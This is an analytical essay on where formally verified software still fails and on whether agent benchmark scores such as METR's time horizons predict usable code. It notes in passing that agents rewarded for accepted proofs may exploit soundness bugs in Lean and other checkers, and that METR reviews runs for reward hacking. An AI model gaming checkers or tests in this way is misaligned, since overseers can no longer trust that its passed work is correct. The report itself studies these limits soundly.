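The successful checks on SSH and FrodoKEM drew on knowledge from outside the project, in the form of someone else's program for SSH and someone else's answers for FrodoKEM. Better AI could make much more use of such knowledge. Philipp suggests having independent agents write several versions from the same standard and comparing them, although agents built on similar models might misread the standard in the same way. Standards bodies could also publish machine-readable specifications, so that a misplaced value would make the proof fail. These remedies help least with new kinds of systems, such as Ariane 5, which had no equivalent of OpenSSH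 to be tested against before its first flight.

### A correct proof about one way of using a library

A project can avoid writing specifications by reusing its developers' existing fuzz harnesses, which are small programs that feed a software library random data to make it crash. In OSS-Verify, from Anthropic and the company Theorem, an agent proves that no input smaller than 64 MB crashes the harness, and fixes any bugs it finds on the way. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project covered 239 harnesses for 123 libraries and uncovered hundreds of bugs.

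But a harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls to the library. Lim and colleagues give the example of a library that lets a program read data in chunks. The library should limit each read to the data that remains, but by mistake it uses the total size of the data as the limit. Suppose there are 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The second read should return the remaining 24 bytes, but it returns 40, including 16 bytes of memory beyond the end of the data.

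The harness in the example reads only once, so the proof that it never crashes is correct. But "verified" here does not mean that the library is safe.

Lim and colleagues invented this library, so the example doesn't show how often real OSS-Verify proofs miss bugs. They used AI agents to write broader harnesses for 29 real libraries, which allow every legal sequence of calls, then checked the harnesses by hand. Proving these harnesses is harder because the proof has to cover sequences of any length. Stronger provers should help, but an agent can build such a harness only if it can find out which sequences are legal, and library documentation often leaves this unclear.

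### Where the bugs were in three verified systems

A distributed system keeps copies of data on several computers, which follow a protocol to stay in agreement. These protocols are hard to implement. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems whose developers had proved their protocol code correct. They read the code, tested it, and spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs.

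| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 |
| Shim layer | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |

The shim layer is the code that connects the verified part of a system to the network and the disk. Most of its 11 bugs came from false assumptions about the environment. Verdi's shim relied on each network read returning a whole request, but requests can arrive in pieces, and a partial one crashed the server. Chapar's algorithms required a reliable network, but its servers sent updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang.

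One of those crashes happened inside a function generated from verified code. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory while building the list of missing requests. The proof did not cover memory limits, so the function satisfied the theorem and still crashed the server.

The specification bugs had not yet caused wrong results, but they could have let a faulty program pass. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer discarded repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had never meant the specification to cover repeated requests, though a user could easily have assumed that it did.

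The worst tool bug was in the program that ran IronFleet's verifier on each file. If the underlying solver crashed, this program could report that everything had passed, even for code that asserted something false. The program misread the verifier's output, and the reasoning about proofs was not at fault.

### Fewer bugs, in fewer places

The same study also provides evidence in favor of verification. Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems and found that 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing bug totals between the two groups, because the unverified systems were large products with many users and the verified ones were research prototypes. But a long search found no bugs in the protocols of the three verified systems, which are the hardest part to get right, and this is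 good evidence that the proofs worked.

One mistake is enough to make unverified code fail, but a mistake in verified code survives only if the specification or the verifier has a second mistake that hides it.

Verification also narrows the search for the remaining bugs. The interface code, specifications and auxiliary tools where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs usually came to only a few hundred lines. The tests they wrote for those places detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They found no bugs in the interface code of IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components.

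Cryptographic libraries show a similar pattern, with more exceptions. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* responds that, over a decade of projects, bugs have repeatedly appeared in wrappers and other unverified parts while large verified parts stayed free of them. Cryspen develops libcrux and so has an interest in this conclusion, but its account agrees with what Fonseca and colleagues found. The other four vulnerabilities are a reason to look beyond unverified code. Errors can also enter when a tool translates a program into the form that the prover uses. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes gaps of this kind in a tool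 for cryptographic code written in Rust.

AI should considerably reduce the risk at the edges of a proof. Agents can test interface code thoroughly and extend a proof to cover it, as they did with the disk and the serial port for xv6. But the proof has to stop somewhere, and beyond that point it depends on a model of the environment. An agent can compare the model with manuals and look for contradictions. It could have learned from public documentation that networks lose and repeat messages, but no manual would have included how much foam forms in a particular tank.

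### A memory bug beneath a verified program

Developers usually prove theorems about a program's source code, but a computer runs the compiled version together with the runtime. *The Prover Is the Judge* lists this gap among the remaining risks because the compiler for Philipp's software is not verified.

*My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) describes lean-zip, a Lean version of zlib that Kim Morrison built with Claude in about 660 sessions between February and April 2026. It reports that the runtime was the problem.

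*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library that April. The tester removed the theorems and documentation to hide the verification from a Claude agent, then gave the agent a weekend to test the code. The agent ran more than 105 million tests with randomly altered inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code but did find two bugs elsewhere.

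The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime. When a program requested a very large amount of memory, the runtime miscalculated the size, set aside a tiny amount, and could then write far beyond it. Attackers often use errors like this to take control of a program. The bug affected every version of Lean until then, and so potentially any Lean program that read data in this way, verified or not. A proposed fix was awaiting approval when the tester updated the post.

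The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which no proof covered. A small malformed file could make the program run out of memory and crash, whereas the standard unzip program rejected such a file safely.

The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but the proofs don't fully account for it. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, even one with no proofs. The main theorem, that decompressing compressed data returns the original, doesn't cover damaged or malicious files. Running the same tests on an unverified Lean version of the library would have helped separate the effect of the proofs from that of the language.

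Compiled code can also give a different answer from the definition that the theorems are about. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. For one extreme input, Lean's logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. The security firm used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof needed an optional feature that lets proofs rely on compiled code, and Lean's list of axioms showed that it had used this feature. The developers merged a fix for a related memory error about three hours after the report and removed the mismatch five days after the report.

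Most mathematical proofs can avoid that feature. Verified software can't avoid the underlying problem so easily, because people run the compiled code. A Lean program that called the function with such an input would have behaved differently from what had been proved about it.

AI can reduce the risk in this layer a great deal, because the work is well defined and many projects share the result. A repair to Lean's runtime protects every program that uses the new version. Researchers can also prove a compiler correct, or prove theorems directly about compiled code, as the seL4 and xv6 teams did. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes an earlier project in which an AI used an existing proof as a template to produce about 7,800 lines of proof for part of a compiler in roughly 96 hours.

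A machine-checked proof of software would still depend on a short list of assumptions. For a verified compiler used for device drivers, *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) lists the assumptions that the proof assistant is correct, that the linker correctly joins the driver to other code, and that the processor follows its official specification. A proof can cover the linker, but only tests on real chips can show whether a particular processor works as specified.

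### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even and to triple it and add one if it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that passed both Lean and nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language.

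The disproof was invalid because it exploited a missing check in Lean's proof kernel. The bug let the kernel accept any statement, including 0 = 1. Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger it, because an earlier stage of Lean would have caught the error. Triggering it required bypassing that stage and sending a specially built definition directly to the kernel.

Kiran Gopinathan isolated the problem and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers say they had a fix an hour later (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). Lean's release note (2026) for the repaired version is dated the same day.

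Nanoda did not have this bug, but the week-old version that accepted the disproof had a different one, which its developer had already fixed. The disproof passed both checkers because the expression that Lean failed to inspect was also one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared Lean's bug because its developers had derived the checker from Lean's code, so its agreement would have been little evidence that the disproof was valid.

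More bugs followed as people used AI to search for them. Lean's release notes (2026) for 10 August list five definite soundness bugs, including the Collatz one. Two of the five could also deceive comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources, unless the user ran an outside checker as well. OpenAI's internal models then found three more ways to prove a false statement, which Lean (2026) fixed on 21 August:

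| Flaw | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|
| The proof kernel's answers depended on the order of earlier questions | No |
| The proof kernel failed to reject a malformed expression | Yes |
| The runtime could corrupt its own memory | No |

All three needed a deliberately constructed input, according to Lean's notes for September, so they were no threat to people checking their own honest work. But when developers reward an AI agent for accepted proofs, its proofs need further checks before anyone trusts them.

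The false disproof lasted three days, and anyone can rerun an old proof after a repair. Both facts count against *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), which concludes from these bugs that the volume of AI-written proofs guarantees that most flaws will go undetected. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, recommended rerunning the proofs for any security-critical software that relied on Lean proofs.

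### How much independent checkers help

A second checker helps greatly against honest mistakes, because a proof that happens to trigger an obscure bug in one checker is very unlikely to trigger a separate bug in another. It protects less against an agent that searches for a proof both checkers will accept. Programmers can also make the same mistake independently, as they seem to have done with the malformed expression.

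Developers can go further by proving a checker correct. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* describes a proof, down to the machine code, that the Milawa proof assistant can never prove a false statement. When the community checked the Riemann proof in November, it had two verified checkers for Lean.

Much software verification relies on automatic solvers, which are far larger than a proof kernel. GNATprove, for example, sends its proof obligations to several of them. A solver looks for a case in which the program would break its specification, and reports success if none exists. Anyone can test a case the solver finds, but the user has nothing to inspect when it reports success.

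A certificate solves this problem by listing the steps of the solver's reasoning. Suppose a solver reports that no values of x and y satisfy all four of these conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

If x were false, condition 1 would make y true, and condition 2 would then fail. So x must be true. But then condition 3 makes y true and condition 4 fails, so the four conditions cannot all hold. A small program can check these steps without searching, and a program that small is practical to verify.

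In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build verified checkers for certificates from several solvers. The project found soundness defects in five solvers and three existing proof checkers. It also produced and checked certificates for all 3,726 solver answers behind the verification of 20 Rust packages, including the new checkers. AI is already reducing how much of this layer must be trusted, by finding bugs and by building checkers that remove the need to trust the solver.

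An error can easily fall outside a proof, as an early version of one checker shows. Philipp's team of agents tested the checker by deliberately introducing faults, one of which swapped the commands that report acceptance and rejection. The altered program still passed verification and printed "verified" every time it rejected a certificate, because the proof covered the decision but not the message. The agents then extended the proof to cover the choice of message, although the few lines that print the words are still trusted without proof.

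Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote in a mailing-list discussion with Schmalz, Kumar and colleagues that he had never seen work spoilt by a soundness bug in a prover, but had seen plenty spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties. Since then, AI has made soundness bugs easier to exploit, but also quicker to find and fix. Unrealistic models still have to be corrected separately for each project, because each system has its own environment and purpose.

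## Do scores on long software tasks predict usable work?

Most software has no machine-checked proof of correctness. Developers test it and review each other's changes, and users find the remaining faults. Benchmarks for software agents usually reproduce only the testing, so a company can't tell from a high score how much of the agent's work its developers could use.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the time horizon, the best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks. By November 2026, the best models had a time horizon of about a working week. METR has also run some of the most useful studies of what the measure leaves out.

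### How METR computes a time horizon

METR gives each agent more than a hundred tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The agent attempts each task six times, and METR's reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking before settling the scores.

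METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the length of the task. In simplified form, the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is 50%. For an agent with a horizon of 4 hours and b = 1, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task.

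A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long the agent can work alone. When agents succeed at a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. METR counts only work that nobody could easily split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task. A typical long task would be debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals another problem.

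From 2019 to 2025, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months, and it has grown faster since. Using a larger set of tasks introduced in January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

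These numbers are rough. In a METR note, the example is Claude Opus 4.5, which had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR was also running short of tasks hard enough for the best models, and by May 2026 it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long they would take people.

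### Tidy tasks and messy tasks

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear goals and results that a program can grade. Human participants generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. That makes the comparison fair, but it also means that nobody starts out familiar with the project. METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Somebody who already knew the project might need much less time.

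Most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the existing code. METR's design excludes much of this context, and many scattered assumptions with it. METR would have good reason not to use a task whose solution depended on an unstated fact that only another team knew, because the task would be unfair to a newcomer. The engineers who reused the Ariane 4 guidance software had such a task.

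To see how much messiness matters, METR's researchers scored the longer tasks in the original paper on 16 features that tend to make real work harder, such as irreversible mistakes and information that the agent has to find. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, and METR still warns readers about this. But agents had been improving about as quickly on those tasks as on the tidier ones. No task had more than half of the 16 features, so the comparison can't show what happens on projects with nearly all of them.

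A lower level of performance on messy work affects forecasts differently from a slower rate of improvement. Suppose an agent's horizon on messy work is a quarter of its horizon on tidy work, and both double every four months. The messy horizon will reach the tidy horizon's current length in eight months. Now suppose the messy horizon doubles only every eight months. After two years, the tidy horizon will have grown 64-fold and the messy one 8-fold, so the tidy horizon will be 32 times as long as the messy one, up from 4 times. The case for expecting general ability to carry over therefore requires the two horizons to grow at similar rates, even if their lengths differ.

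METR found the same pattern when it compared different kinds of work. Horizons grew at similar rates in several fields, but their lengths differed widely. According to METR's note, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models processed images poorly. OpenAI's newer models are much better at using computers, so that gap may have shrunk.

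The same author mentions that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. This doesn't fit the method, because price should be a reasonable guide to how many hours a job takes. The author admits to not knowing why price failed to predict success. Length may matter less to an agent than it appears to on METR's tasks, or clients may price jobs badly.

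### When people review work that passed the tests

METR has studied automatic grading more directly than the other limits of its work, by asking people to read the code. In METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, one with 8 million lines of code and the other with 100,000. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task. The agent's code passed the developers' tests, which the agent had not seen, in 38% of runs.

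METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's changes, four of which had passed the tests. They judged that none was ready to merge into the project's official code. They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to repair each change, or 26 minutes for each of the four that had passed. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to complete each task.

All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting or typing rules, and two had other quality problems. One got the main behaviour wrong even though it had passed every test. These results are weak evidence about current agents, because the sample was tiny, the agent's tools were basic and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old. The reviewers also weren't the projects' maintainers, who might have been stricter or more lenient.

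For a larger study published in March, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 changes that five models had written for 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark contains 500 real problems from open-source projects and grades each solution by running tests. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change. It also included 47 changes written by people that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. Accepting a change is therefore partly a matter of taste, so METR adjusted for this by dividing every model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%.

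After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average when based on maintainers' decisions rather than test results. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests.

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the change didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. How often they gave each reason depended on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing changes that got the main behaviour wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many solutions that would once have failed the tests now passed and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

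A change that does the wrong thing or breaks something else is clearly dangerous in a critical system, while a badly formatted one may be harmless. METR expects that better instructions could remove many of the complaints about quality. But quality also includes whatever helps people find scattered assumptions later. On Ariane 5, the source code did not include the reason for leaving the horizontal bias unprotected, and a reviewer today might list that as only a documentation fault. Quality problems can also accumulate, as *SlopCodeBench* (2026) found when it had agents repeatedly extend their own code.

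### A horizon of 50 minutes or 8

METR also worked out each model's time horizon twice from the same data, once using the tests and once using the maintainers' decisions:

| Model | Horizon when tests decide | Horizon when maintainers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
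| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first both by test results and by maintainers' decisions. But GPT-5 ranked second by test results and tied for last by maintainers' decisions, so the tests were a poor basis for choosing between models close to the top. The time horizons are less reliable than METR's usual ones because the benchmark's problems don't vary much in length.

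METR's study gives strong evidence that tests overstated how much work was usable, but its data are too noisy to show whether the gap was growing. Approval by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, a difference that was not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that had led the field on release. For scikit-learn, approval rose faster than test scores.

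Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write them to check one particular solution, so they may reject others that work. This doesn't seem to have affected METR's result much. Maintainers reviewed a small sample of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid solution among them for only one problem.

Each model had a single attempt and no chance to respond to the reviewer, which put the models at a disadvantage. Human developers usually revise their work after comments, and an agent could do the same. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 24-point gap may no longer hold for current models.

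The problems were also small, and the original human solutions changed about 17 lines on average. A maintainer can read that much code closely, but a violated assumption would be much easier to miss in a change of several thousand lines. A maintainer's approval is better evidence that code is usable than a passed test, but it depends on what the maintainer knows, and competent reviewers approved the Ariane 5 software that failed in flight.

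### Agents at work inside OpenAI

By late 2026, AI companies had begun to publish figures on the work their own researchers give to agents. These tasks come from real projects, so they avoid some of the tidiness of a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets out how often the company's agents succeed, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates:

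| Time a person would need | Completed without human help, March | Completed without human help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success on both groups of tasks at least doubled in seven months, which suggests that progress isn't limited to tidy benchmarks. However, OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. If they learned which tasks agents do well and delegated more of those, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same.

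The October figures also look low compared with METR's time horizon. METR's latest results suggest that GPT-6 Astra succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person a working week, while OpenAI's agents completed slightly fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the time horizon on delegated work is less than a tenth as long.

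Several differences make that comparison unfair. OpenAI counts a task as a success only if nobody had to step in, and some of the agents may have run on weaker models. Its estimates of human time may also assume researchers who already know the company's code and so work faster than the newcomers METR hires. A task rated at four hours by OpenAI could therefore be rated much longer by METR. Even so, a manager who read "a working week" as an even chance of success on any week-long project would probably be disappointed.

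Between August and mid-October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve its models. Serving code has to work with particular hardware, other services and changing demand, so it probably depends on more scattered assumptions than monitoring does. But the serving tasks may also have been longer or harder, and we can't tell from the two percentages which explanation is right.

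For a safety-critical project, the spread between 79% and 25% is more useful than any average. Both kinds of work happen in one company, with the same agents and skilled users, and an overall success rate would have been far from the actual rate for either.

According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI had also reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's success charts left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which matters because an unnoticed fault may be recorded as uncertain or as a success. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

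### Fast progress on well-specified work

Outside evaluators have specified which kind of work is improving so fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent more than eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and studied internal data.

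METR concluded that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The supporting benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Anthropic had most of the strongest evidence removed from the published version, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

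The finding applies to "well-specified" tasks, which limits what it can predict. The benchmarks in such an index consist largely of tasks with clear goals and scores, and a model could improve quickly on those but at a different rate on work without clear goals or scores. METR (2026) made a similar distinction when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of the model's performance on one test and information from Anthropic.

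In its November update, METR tested models on some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on an account in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

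Designing a good test is somewhat like writing a good specification, since both require deciding what matters before anyone can measure it. The failure is therefore relevant to the plan to have AI specify large systems as well as build them. But it is one round of results, which doesn't show how quickly models are improving at such work. A complete failure can also hide progress, because a nearly useful design counts the same as a hopeless one.

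Lack of judgement is only one difficulty. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) contains more than a thousand long professional tasks from 55 fields, developed with over 250 industry experts. In June, agents fully passed fewer than 1% of the hardest tasks on average, even though the results are verifiable.

That average covers many combinations of models and harnesses, so the best one may have scored considerably higher. It also predates GPT-6 Astra, which set a record on the same benchmark, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The June result is therefore better evidence that professional work was hard for agents in early 2026 than that it is hard for them now.

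### Twice the code and the same share of reverts

Benchmarks and company estimates both depend on grades given soon after the agent finishes. Field studies can track whether developers keep the code once it is in use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise.

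This is encouraging evidence for AI-written code. If agents had regularly broken the firm's software in ways that tests and reviewers missed, developers would have had to undo more of the agents' changes. The evidence is also more recent than METR's reviews, and it measures what developers did with code in use rather than what they said they would do.

If a firm makes more changes and reverts the same share of them, it still has more reverts. A firm that reverts 2% of its changes and doubles its output from 10,000 changes to 20,000 will see reverts rise from 200 to 400. Twice as many faults may be acceptable for twice as much work in most software, but the total matters more than the share in a system where any one fault could kill somebody.

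More code doesn't always lead to more finished software either. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Something other than writing code must have limited releases, perhaps review, testing or deciding what to build. Large systems involve a lot of that other work, so a benchmark that measures only coding will tend to overstate how much AI can speed up a project.

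Reverts are a poor way to detect violations of scattered assumptions. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. A violated assumption may cause no trouble until conditions shift, and by then other code may depend on the change that violated it, so developers will repair the fault with a new change, which adds to the firm's output.

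The Ariane 5 failure would not have appeared in such data, because there was no recent code change to revert. The new rocket had made an old assumption in the code false.

Even if developers did revert every change that violated an assumption, a rare fault would be hard to see. Suppose a firm normally reverts 2% of its changes, and AI adds one serious violation in every thousand. The share of reverted changes would rise from 2.0% to 2.1%. In a sample of 10,000 changes, the standard error of the share is:

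√(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000) ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The rise is smaller than the standard error, so it would look like chance, yet the sample would contain about ten serious violations. Researchers could find these violations only by tracing failures in working systems back to false assumptions.

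## From usually succeeding to almost never failing

An agent that broke a critical assumption in one out of every thousand changes would have a 99.9% success rate. That rate would be excellent for an online shop, but a team maintaining flight software could not accept it.

An agent that often makes mistakes can still produce a system that rarely fails in use if something catches those mistakes. Researchers have much better data on agents' mistakes than on failures of the finished systems, so it makes sense to start with the mistakes.

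### Sixteen right answers in a row

The best models get nearly all easy questions right when asked each one once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could get such questions right every time. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. The researchers asked each model every question six times and used the results to estimate the chance that it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers.

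| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 86% over 16 tries. Single-try scores ranked these seven models in the right order of reliability but predicted the gaps between them poorly. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind over 16, although refusals account for 4.4 of those points.

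If each try were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra would answer correctly 16 times in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It did better because most of its mistakes were on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. Its chance of answering the same question correctly four times was 97.5%, almost as high as its 97.8% chance of answering it correctly once.

Success on one version of a question was weaker evidence of success on another version. Each family contained four versions of a question. For the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any mistake, the model made mistakes on only one version and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. A company that tested an agent a hundred times on one version of a task could therefore miss the version on which it fails.

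These percentages overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly during the test's development. People working without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but they were not tested repeatedly. About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading pictures. On questions about mathematics and following rules, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% over 16 tries, so the results are more worrying for a system that relies on cameras than for an agent that edits code.

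More reasoning also helped with text. On the mathematics and rule-following questions, Gemini 4 Carbon's score over 16 tries rose from 55.1% at its low reasoning setting to 97.5% at its high one. On the picture questions, it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

### Consistent, robust, predictable and safe

Agents can be unreliable in ways that asking the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. The Princeton researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks such as researching a question on the web, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench.

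| Dimension | What the researchers tested | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five runs of a task end the same way, with similar steps and costs | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and failing tools | Good with formats and tools, but uneven with rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Better on average, but on GAIA no better at picking out failures |
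| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm that could do | Fewer violations |

The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. The researchers left safety out of the average because good scores on the other dimensions could hide a rare catastrophe.

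This finding doesn't mean that newer agents fail as often as older ones. The researchers wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy, so they scored the consistency of results on each task as:

(2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that fails every time scores a perfect 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. An agent could therefore become far more useful while its consistency score falls. The researchers designed the measure this way because they think a team can work around an agent that always fails on the same tasks more easily than one that fails unpredictably.

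Predictability matters for the same reason. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time. Its confidence is right on average, but its user can't tell which tasks to check. On the airline tasks, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence ratings that were even modestly useful for deciding which tasks to check. A plan in which agents pass doubtful cases to a person depends on their confidence being lower on the tasks they are more likely to fail.

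The Princeton study includes none of the GPT-6 models, and more recent results are more encouraging. In Kelly and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra gave fewer than 16 right answers 16.6% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra 7.6%. The rate fell from 50.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 26.3% for Fable 5.2. These results don't contradict the Princeton finding, because the test used short questions rather than long tasks and its measure improves whenever accuracy does. But they show that failures under repetition can halve from one version of a model to a slightly later one.

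### From a 50% horizon to a 99% one

For long tasks, the nearest equivalent is a time horizon at a higher success rate. METR reports an 80% horizon as well as the 50% horizon described in the previous section. The curve given there connects the two:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/b)

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon, h, of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The rest depends on the slope of the curve, b. Two illustrative values give very different results:

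| Slope, b | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 83 seconds |
| 0.6 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 14 minutes | 4 seconds |

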